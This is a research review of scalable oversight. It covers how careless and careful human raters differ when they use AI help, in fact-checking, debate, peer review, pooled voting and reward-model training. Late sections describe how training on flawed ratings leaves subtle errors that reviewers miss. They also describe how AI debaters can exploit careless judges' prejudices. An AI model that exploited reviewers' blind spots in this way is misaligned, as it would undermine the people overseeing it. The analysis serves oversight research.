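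People who outsource their work can therefore appear to be the best workers on a project. In the keystroke study of 928 people, those who outsourced their answers outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations. At that largest gap, a typical outsourcer would score higher than about 93% of honest participants. But outsourcers answered questionnaires less consistently, which suggests they paid less attention when they had to give their own views. If so, AI use made careless people look more careful than the careful ones.

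Restricting AI use can expose differences between workers that were hidden when they used it. In the follow-up to the first Mechanical Turk study, asking people not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But people who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. Xu and Malkin similarly found that disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. Some workers had apparently been using AI to make up for low effort or poor writing, but neither study separates the two explanations.

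Careless work was common before chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes studies by the psychologist Litman from 2018 to 2023, which traced low-quality data on Mechanical Turk mostly to people rather than bots. Chatbots give such people a way to hand in good work.

There is little evidence yet on what leads people to outsource. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered trial with about 3,000 participants, tests technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties. It is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

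### Peer reviewers who revised their reviews

Peer reviewers judge scientific papers rather than an AI's output, but they face a similar temptation to outsource the work, because they have to find the faults in a long document and nobody sees how carefully they read it. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that the AI-detection company Pangram Labs had classed about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

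A year earlier, the same conference had tested AI help that gave reviewers more work instead of doing it for them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in each review. A reviewer who complained of missing experiments, for example, might be asked which ones. Reviewers received the comments about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore them.

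The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviews that received it, reviewers revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, and the others hardly changed. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their earlier versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. In these 100 cases the reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the average revision may have been a smaller improvement.

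Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise than those who submitted close to it or late. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the early reviewers were better organised and perhaps already more engaged. If so, the help went mainly to people who needed it least, which would tend to widen the gap between careful and careless reviewers. Unlike a suggested label, which a careless annotator can simply accept, a request for more detail only gives a careless reviewer more work.

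However, submitting early is a rough measure of diligence, since careful reviewers may submit late because they spent longer on the paper, and careless ones may rush to finish. Early reviewers also had more time to revise, with or without feedback. To show that feedback widened the gap, the researchers would need to find that it raised the revision rate more among early reviewers than late ones, and that early reviewers' first drafts were already better.

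## Experiments with AI-assisted raters

AI help seems to do less for raters who are already accurate, and showing them the AI's verdict can make them less accurate. But most experiments report only averages, and none of the studies here measured diligence. Google DeepMind tested the nearest substitutes, a bonus for accuracy and practice at the task, on fact-checkers. The clearest figures on individual raters come from another experiment, in which people who saw an AI's answer got much more similar scores than people who worked alone.

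Companies may not yet use the methods that these experiments test. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues tested fact-checkers on 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in reply to real users. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer. The researchers also trained a Gemini model to check the sentences by searching the web.

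The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while the 475 people who judged them without its help were right 75.1% of the time. But the AI made many of its mistakes on sentences where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to test it, so it might work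 slightly less well on new ones.

Sending people only the doubtful cases makes their diligence matter more on each case they see. In the earlier two-rater example, the careful rater leads by 0.9 points when the assistant is right 90% of the time, but would lead by 12.6 points if it were right only 60% of the time. But nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences and handled about 125 of those alone, so even the most careful rater could not have corrected them.

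### Ten ways to show the AI's work

In a second wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people and gave them only sentences that the AI was fairly unsure about. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected from them. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a simple debate, with a case for each side. All the displays included a warning that the information could be misleading.

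The table shows the accuracy of five of the groups on the 280 most doubtful sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI-right cases | AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
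| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the same group's other two scores. One chart in the paper shows unaided accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but 67.3% fits the separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

Only the quotations clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent the overreliance. A verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also caused it, while a verdict on its own had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. The debate display contained twice as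 much text as any other, so raters may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues report averages for each group, not results for individual raters. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, accuracy on cases the AI got wrong fell from 61.5% to about 45%. This drop could mean that about a quarter of raters accepted every wrong verdict while the others judged as well as they would have alone, or that every rater accepted about a quarter of the wrong verdicts without thinking. AI help has opened a wide gap between raters only in the first case, where a company could close it by retraining or replacing the raters who accept everything.

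The study's only other sign of diligence is how long raters took. Every kind of help made them slower on average, and search results alone slowed them most. So overreliance doesn't seem to come from most raters glancing at a verdict and moving on, although some may have done so despite the slower average. Raters with help also had more to read, so the extra time doesn't prove that they checked more.

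### A bonus for accuracy

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with new raters and a bonus. Anyone who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right earned an extra payment equal to their hourly rate.

| Accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gain from the help | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |

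The bonus slowed raters down by about the same amount in each condition, so it probably made them try harder. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Among raters without AI help, accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though the rise is barely distinguishable from chance. People found these sentences harder too, so effort may have mattered more on them.

Trying harder didn't protect raters from the AI's wrong verdicts. When the AI was wrong, raters with the bonus did much worse if they saw its reasoning and verdicts than if they worked alone. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people with both pay and feedback rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, so the feedback may explain the difference.

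With the bonus, the gain from the quotations was no longer distinguishable from zero. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of AI help, but the drop from 6 points to 3.5 could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, it suggests that evidence helps people who try hard less, perhaps because they would have found it themselves.

A bonus is an imperfect substitute for habitual diligence because it only makes a whole group somewhat keener for an hour or two. The least accurate raters also had little reason to work for this bonus, so it may have motivated the wrong people. Someone who is right 67% of the time and rates 36 sentences has only about a 6% chance of getting the required 80% right.

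### Raters who had practised

A third wave drew on the same pool of raters after they had practised on this and other fact-checking tasks. An average of 471 people took part in each of four conditions. Those working alone judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Quotations no longer made a detectable difference to these raters. The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence score had no clear effect.

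Practice may also explain much of the study's best result. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences by sending the doubtful ones to people who could see quotations and taking the majority answer. They compared this with 89.3% for unaided raters in the first wave, but the 264 people behind the higher figure could include anyone who had taken part before. When practised raters handled the doubtful sentences in the third wave, overall accuracy was 90.3% if they worked alone and 90.5% if they saw quotations, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points between groups with similar practice.

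The full display also narrowed the gap between more and less practised raters, mainly by lowering the more practised raters' scores. Without help, the practised raters led by 6.8 points on the doubtful sentences. With the full display, they scored 70.0%, while the less practised raters of the second wave scored slightly above their unaided 67.3%, so the lead was less than 3 points. This comparison is rough because the two waves took place at different times.

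Careful raters may respond in much the same way. Someone who already opens several sources has little to gain from AI-collected quotations, and could abandon a good independent judgment by deferring to the AI's verdict. Quotations would then narrow the gap by helping careless raters, while verdicts would narrow it partly by making careful raters less accurate. In the earlier two-rater calculation, evidence without a verdict would widen the gap, but only under the assumption that it helps no one except people who check. The outcome depends on whether careless raters read quotations put in front of them, which the DeepMind study can't show.

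Practice is a worse proxy for diligence than pay because it mainly improves skill. A practised rater knows where to look and how to apply the rules, so they may be more accurate than a beginner while checking less. The raters who kept returning may also have been more skilled or motivated from the start. If so, some of the improvement came from weaker raters leaving, not from practice.

### People who became surer of wrong answers

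Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency undermines oversight when people have plenty of time to check. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

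Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about 20 minutes of online research, participants gave a final estimate. About half of them also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The suggested questions didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, and people who saw only GPT-4's answer scored 74%. After doing their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research was still of some use, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

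In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues quote participants' accounts of their own research. Many took finding no clear contradiction as a sign that the AI was right. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

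Few raters of chatbot answers get 20 minutes to check a single item, so these participants were fairly diligent by ordinary standards. They seem to have struggled because they lacked skill, since someone who can't follow a legal argument may read about it for a long time without finding the mistake. So making careless raters spend longer on such questions might do little to help them catch up.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI output. Their results show far more about how raters differ than the averages do.

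| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 73% | 6 points |

Average scores were almost the same with and without AI, but individual scores varied much less with it. The two best people without AI scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. The two worst without AI scored 50% and 58.3%, lower than 98% of the people who saw GPT-4's answers.

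The small spread in scores suggests that most people who had AI help largely followed it. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, luck alone would give scores on a 48-question test a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer varied less than that. Someone who copied every answer would score exactly 75%, so more copying brings people's scores closer to that figure.

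GPT-4's answers therefore seem to have helped the weakest people and held back the strongest. The evidence is limited, because there were only ten people without AI and the researchers didn't assign them at random. The scores also don't show whether the best two were more careful or just better at research. The researchers asked participants to record their screens, so they may have a record of how thoroughly each person checked, but their main results don't compare it with accuracy.

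The researchers tried to copy the two best performers by training GPT-4o on 72 records of how these people had done their research. The model did no better than when the researchers simply asked it the questions.

Pay made little visible difference here either. The last 39 of the 106 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. They scored about 75% with the suggested questions and 74% without them, while participants not offered the bonus scored 72% and 74%. Those offered the bonus also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. However, the researchers changed the instructions when they introduced the bonus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

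### Catching errors in conversation

In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four questions each on the same subjects. People could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, but couldn't look anything up. Asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People who used it scored 69%, below its own 75%. Those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. They did better than the others when GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

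Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. The researchers read those 72 conversations. In 40, participants had caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from what it told them. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer this time. So only about a fifth of participants corrected the AI by questioning it well, and others were right partly by luck.

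This experiment examined how individuals differed in skill, but not in diligence. People who were better with numbers scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.25), while scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test made no clear difference. Four questions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well, which would weaken any correlation. The researchers also replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question, which removed some of the least diligent participants before the analysis.

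### Two people missing from an influential result

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) contributed to early optimism about AI-assisted raters. It used a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, then test whether ordinary people can use the AI to approach the experts' level. Bridgers describes the DeepMind fact-checking experiments as a similar set-up.

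Bowman and colleagues hired ten people and gave five of them specialised exam questions. The other five had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Both groups could chat freely with an AI model.

| | People alone | AI alone, best method | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

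These averages leave out the best person in each group. Without AI, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues excluded the two because both did better alone than the AI did, so their results couldn't test whether an AI could help people who were worse at the task than it was. They thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, which are matters of skill.

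The exclusion suited the experiment's purpose, but it removed the people whose results would best show whether AI help narrows gaps. On the exam questions, the best person led the others by 27 points without AI. With AI, the others rose to 75%, but the paper doesn't give the best person's score with AI, so we can't tell how much of the lead remained. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the two out makes it harder to notice when AI help fails. Their main results for individuals are those two unaided scores and that every remaining participant scored above 71% with AI.

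Diligence probably varied little among these participants. Bowman and colleagues report that all of them made a serious effort and sent several pages of questions and comments. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which made it easier to work out when to trust the AI.

Recchia and colleagues later re-examined the conversations. People had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages before right answers to exam questions and 5.6 before wrong ones. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the AI when they didn't. This strategy can beat either the person or the AI alone because each can answer questions that the other can't, but it involves no real checking. Its advantage would also shrink as AI models become able to answer questions that only people could answer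 before.

The number of messages is therefore a poor measure of diligence. People send more messages when they find a question hard, and they are more likely to get hard questions wrong. A researcher who used it to rank these participants might wrongly conclude that diligence makes people less accurate.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) wrote critiques of an AI's output to help people assess it. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. These results compare average performance, so they don't show whether careful and careless people used the critiques differently.

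### Debates with human judges

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. The method works only if true answers are generally easier to defend convincingly than false ones. Researchers often compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes early results with human judges as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge.

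*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) divided its judges into people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% in the mainstream group and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the sceptics, so the small gap between them barely changed. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate can therefore help people with different starting beliefs about equally, but the experiment does not show whether it helps careful and careless readers equally.

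Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

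The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. Judges in that group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so even guessing at random would have raised their scores on average. The difference between the final scores, 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, could easily be due to chance.

Each person judged a single debate, so the experiment can't measure how accurate any individual was. Carro and colleagues did compare people by how confident they were beforehand. The less confident gained about 4 points more from debate, but this difference could be due to chance. Confidence after the debate was more informative, as judges were right 61.3% of the time overall but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. However, confidence isn't a measure of diligence, since a judge can be sure after reading only one argument.

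Debate might work quite differently for careless judges. The debaters in this experiment wrote up to about 600 words in total, in short turns meant to hold the judge's attention. A judge who reads only one side is effectively in a consultancy, which didn't help people here. If careful judges read both sides and careless ones don't, debate could widen the gap between them. None of these experiments recorded what judges read.

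### Experts who gave their own score first

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts would notice errors planted in an AI's scores. Twelve people with teaching experience first worked alone, scoring 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analyzed 26 of these errors.

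The experts disagreed with 44% of the AI scores that had planted errors and 10% of those that were good. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

When the AI's scores were unaltered, AI help brought the experts' scores closer to the right answers and to each other. Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, with 8 of the 12 experts improving, and the typical spread of their scores for the same item fell from 0.98 to 0.85. But no group scored the videos twice without AI, so scoring them a second time may explain some of the improvement. The right answers also came from a researcher who had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' own unaided scores as the standard instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

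Carelessness would have a different effect here than in pre-annotation. These experts had already given their own score and kept it if they did nothing, so a careless expert would be more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The experts revised only 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the AI's score was good.

All 12 experts saw the same 26 planted errors and caught about 11 of them on average. The main results don't show whether everyone caught about 11 or some caught 20 and others 3. Dong and colleagues have released the individual ratings, though, so other researchers could calculate each expert's catch rate and compare it with their accuracy before seeing the AI's scores.

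## What uneven care does to a pooled judgment

Pooling several people's judgments cancels out the random errors that carelessness causes, but not the errors people share because they carelessly copied the same AI. If most of a group copies a wrong answer, a majority vote overrides the few who checked and objected. Letting a single objection trigger a second look gives those few more influence, but it also sends many correct answers back for review.

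### What a majority vote assumes

Organisations collect several ratings of each item because one person may misread a question or click the wrong button, and others are unlikely to make the same slip. The Condorcet jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. If each voter is right more than half the time, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Five such raters who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority about 84% of the time, and 25 have one about 98% of the time. But Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that voting makes the result worse if each voter is right less than half the time.

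An AI assistant can break both assumptions at once. When the AI is wrong about a case, everyone who copies it is wrong too, so the average rater may be right less than half the time. The copiers also all make the same mistake.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses a model that fits this situation, although voting theorists devised it for influential people. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. A large enough group is almost certain to be right, however bad the leader is, if

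π < Δp / (1 + Δp),

where Δp is how much likelier voters are to choose the right answer than its strongest rival when they judge for themselves. If raters are right 80% of the time on a two-answer question, Δp is 0.6 and the limit is 37.5%. If they copy the AI more often than that, adding raters makes the majority less reliable on AI-wrong cases.

Karge also shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters' answers is π². At the 37.5% limit, the correlation is only 0.14, which a manager could easily think is harmless.

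### Five raters and one wrong answer

Suppose an AI's verdict is wrong and five raters decide whether to accept it. Each rater is right 80% of the time when they check the verdict, and copies the AI when they don't. The table shows how often different teams get such a case right.

| Team | Majority is right | At least one rater is right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, each right 70% of the time | 84% | 99.8% |
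| All check 50% of the time | 32% | 92% |
| All check 42% of the time | 21% | 87% |
| Two check 90% of the time, three check 10% | 12% | 94% |
| Three check 90% of the time, two check 10% | 44% | 98% |

When all five raters check half the time, each is right 40% of the time, which is too low for voting to help. With 25 such raters, the majority would be right only 15% of the time, even less often than with five.

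The team with two careful raters does worst. Each careful rater is right 72% of the time, but even when both object to the AI's verdict, they need at least one of the three careless raters to join them, which happens only 22% of the time.

This team also checks less on average than the one in which everyone checks half the time (42% compared with 50%), which explains part of the drop from 32% to 12%. Five raters who each checked 42% of the time would have a correct majority 21% of the time, so uneven care alone accounts for the fall from 21% to 12%. Uneven care lowers accuracy here because the careful raters are outnumbered. If one careless rater became careful, the majority would be right 44% of the time, about as often as if five people split that larger amount of checking equally.

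Some pooling methods remove the careful raters' views altogether. For example, if three of NVIDIA's five raters had broken the rules and copied the same language model, keeping only the three closest scores would have discarded the other two raters' scores.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and raters wrongly reject 5% of its correct verdicts, as in the earlier two-rater example. The majority vote of the team with two careful raters is then right on 91% of all cases, compared with 84% for the team without AI. But the AI alone would have been right on 90%, so the organisation gains only one percentage point by employing five raters.

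### What unanimous agreement is worth

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. They study panels of AI systems, but their calculations apply equally to people. Five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time all agree on only 17% of cases, and they are right on 98.6% of those. Five careless raters who use the same assistant as before and each check its answers 10% of the time all agree on 94% of cases, and they are right on 93% of those. Their agreement adds little, because the assistant alone is right 90% of the time.

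Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often it would split if its members judged independently. This comparison can mislead, because people also agree more when the questions are easy or when some raters are much better than others.

AI help doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) describes a cancer diagnosis experiment in which people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors than people who had none. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the majorities of simulated committees 70.5%. With it, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and majorities 82.6%, so voting added about 7 points instead of 3. Perhaps the unaided participants misread many of the same difficult cases, and the AI corrected those mistakes. But the averages cover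 all cases, so they could improve even if committees did worse when the AI was wrong.

### Letting one objection count

An organisation could instead send a case to an expert whenever any rater objects to the AI's verdict. In the team with two careful raters, someone objects to a wrong verdict about 94% of the time. Uneven care helps under this rule, because in a team of five who each check 42% of the time, someone would object only 87% of the time.

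However, this rule produces many more false alarms. The next table assumes that the same team reviews 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and that checkers again reject 5% of correct verdicts.

| Objections needed for a second look | Wrong verdicts caught | Correct verdicts sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12 | 0 |
| Two | 61 | 3 |
| One | 94 | 91 |

Requiring two objections instead of three catches 49 more mistakes and adds only three needless reviews. Requiring only one catches another 33 but adds 88 needless reviews, which is worthwhile if missing a mistake is more than about 2.7 times as bad as reviewing a correct verdict. The trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 verdicts were wrong, the one-objection rule would catch about nine of them and cause about 101 needless reviews. An expert doing that many needless reviews could become careless too.

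*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested such rules on 28 language models that voted on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Setting the required number of votes by the severity of each kind of error cut losses by 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to 16%, so most of the benefit came from not defaulting to a majority.

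Li and Hai also show that adding voters can't eliminate shared errors. In their model, a majority vote of infinitely many AI judges, each right 80% of the time, would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as one judge, depending on how correlated their errors are. The one-objection rule has a similar weakness, because its 94% catch rate holds only if checkers err independently. If a fifth of the AI's wrong verdicts fooled everyone who checked them and the rest fooled nobody, each check would still succeed 80% of the time on average, but the rule would catch only 79% of the mistakes.

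A different approach is to hide the AI's verdict from people. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this procedure using judgments that people had already made without AI in ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and misinformation. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

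But the tree did 12 points worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong, and those cases matter most for oversight. When the AI was right, the tree did 10 points better. This is because the tree corrects a wrong AI only if both people are right, which happens just 49% of the time if they are independent and each right 70% of the time. When the AI is right, the tree gives a wrong answer only if both people are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

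The tree also narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, it beat AI advice by 8 points for people with low unaided accuracy and by about 2 points for those with high unaided accuracy. Berger and colleagues grouped people by accuracy, so this result is mainly about skill. But independent judgment should also make carelessness easier to notice. Someone who guesses on a two-answer question will disagree with the AI about half the time and trigger a tie-break, whereas nobody notices when someone copies the AI's mistakes. The tie-breaks add a lot of work, though, because a second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

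### Giving reliable raters more weight

An organisation could give more weight to better raters instead of counting every vote equally. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how to weight responses among the open problems about human judges. The difficulty is identifying the better raters without knowing the right answers.

The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates each rater's reliability from how raters agree with each other. It usually starts by treating the majority answer to each item as the truth. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and uses those estimates to work out the most likely answers again, with more weight on raters who seem reliable. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and a rater who is equally accurate on both,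 the weight of that rater's vote is

log(a / (1 − a)),

where a is the rater's estimated accuracy.

The standard method for pooling judgments assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If so, only the true answer can make raters agree more often than chance. When several raters copy the same AI, its verdict also makes them agree, and the method can return that verdict as the true answer even when it is wrong.

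In the team with two careful raters, the careless ones agree with the AI on 99% of cases and the careful ones on 89%. The method would therefore rate the careless raters as about 99% accurate and the careful ones as about 89% accurate, when the careless raters are really 90% accurate and the careful ones 93%. Each careless vote would count about twice as much as a careful one. If one careless rater sided with both careful ones, their three votes would win a simple majority, but under this method they would only roughly balance the other two.

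Items with known answers would correct these estimates if the AI got enough of them wrong. An organisation that knows what the AI advised can also check how often each rater departs from that advice. This is harder if annotators secretly consult a chatbot, because the organisation doesn't know what advice they saw.

Judgments can also be weighted by raters' own confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had read debates between two AI systems. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes 62.5% and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%, so pooling added little. Weighting by confidence would favour careful judges if confidence rose with care. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, access to AI raised people's confidence, so the weighting may also favour people who carelessly copy the AI's answers.

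Discussion doesn't reliably help a correct minority prevail either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 63.0% of the time before they discussed a debate with other judges and 62.2% afterwards. The researchers also ran panels of seven AI judges, some of which they had instructed to hold a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, and they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. AI judges may not behave like people, but a careful rater whose colleagues have all seen the same AI verdict faces a similar kind of majority.

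### What a model learns from pooled ratings

Random carelessness weakens the training signal, but raters who copy the same AI assistant can reverse it. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a flawed one, and their assistant wrongly recommends the flawed one. The team with two careful raters picks the flawed answer by majority 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which turns preferences into scores, the flawed answer would score about 2 points higher.

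Majority voting makes this error larger because a majority label usually discards the careful raters' objections. A reward model trained on every vote separately would put the flawed answer just 0.7 points ahead, since only 66% of the individual votes favour it.

Training on such ratings gradually changes which errors a model makes. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 12% of the subtle ones, and training removes every error they catch. The model is left with 10 obvious errors and 88 subtle ones. It makes about half as many errors as before, but the same raters would now catch only 20% of them, down from 51%. This can happen without any intent to deceive. It would be worse if subtle errors made answers more appealing, because training would then encourage them.

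*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about using AI agents to research how to keep more advanced AI safe. Much of this research depends on judgments that people get systematically wrong, such as how far laboratory test results apply to real use. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

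Their argument is about errors that people in general overlook. Uneven care adds errors that a careful reviewer would catch but most of the team never looks for. A developer may be able to fix these errors by making reviewers more diligent, but can't fix the first kind that way.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining evidence. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe but all rest on the same mistaken assumption, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent results would. In many fields, later work exposes such mistakes, but a developer that wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe may release it before anyone finds the error. This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how common such errors would be.

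### How good a debate judge has to be

Irving and Askell argue that debate between AI systems amplifies the qualities of its judge. A judge who can follow an argument and check facts may reach conclusions they couldn't have reached alone, because an honest debater points out where to look. But if a judge readily accepts claims that fit their prejudices, the debaters have a reason to exploit those prejudices. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and note that the threshold could vary a great deal between questions.

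Diligence matters here as well as ability, since even a capable judge may read only one side. But a debater in training faces many judges, so the quality of the whole pool matters more than that of any one judge. Suppose careful judges choose the honest side 80% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time, because a false story often sounds better at a glance. The honest side then wins more than half of debates if over a quarter of the judges are careful. If careless judges chose the honest side only 20% of the time, more than half of the judges would have to be careful. If careless judges chose at random, the honest side would win more than half of debates with even a few careful judges, though the training signal would be weak.

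The threshold argument therefore still holds when judges are unevenly careful, but as a claim about the mix of judges. The required mix can also change during training, because 40% may fall towards 20% as debaters learn what impresses a careless reader.

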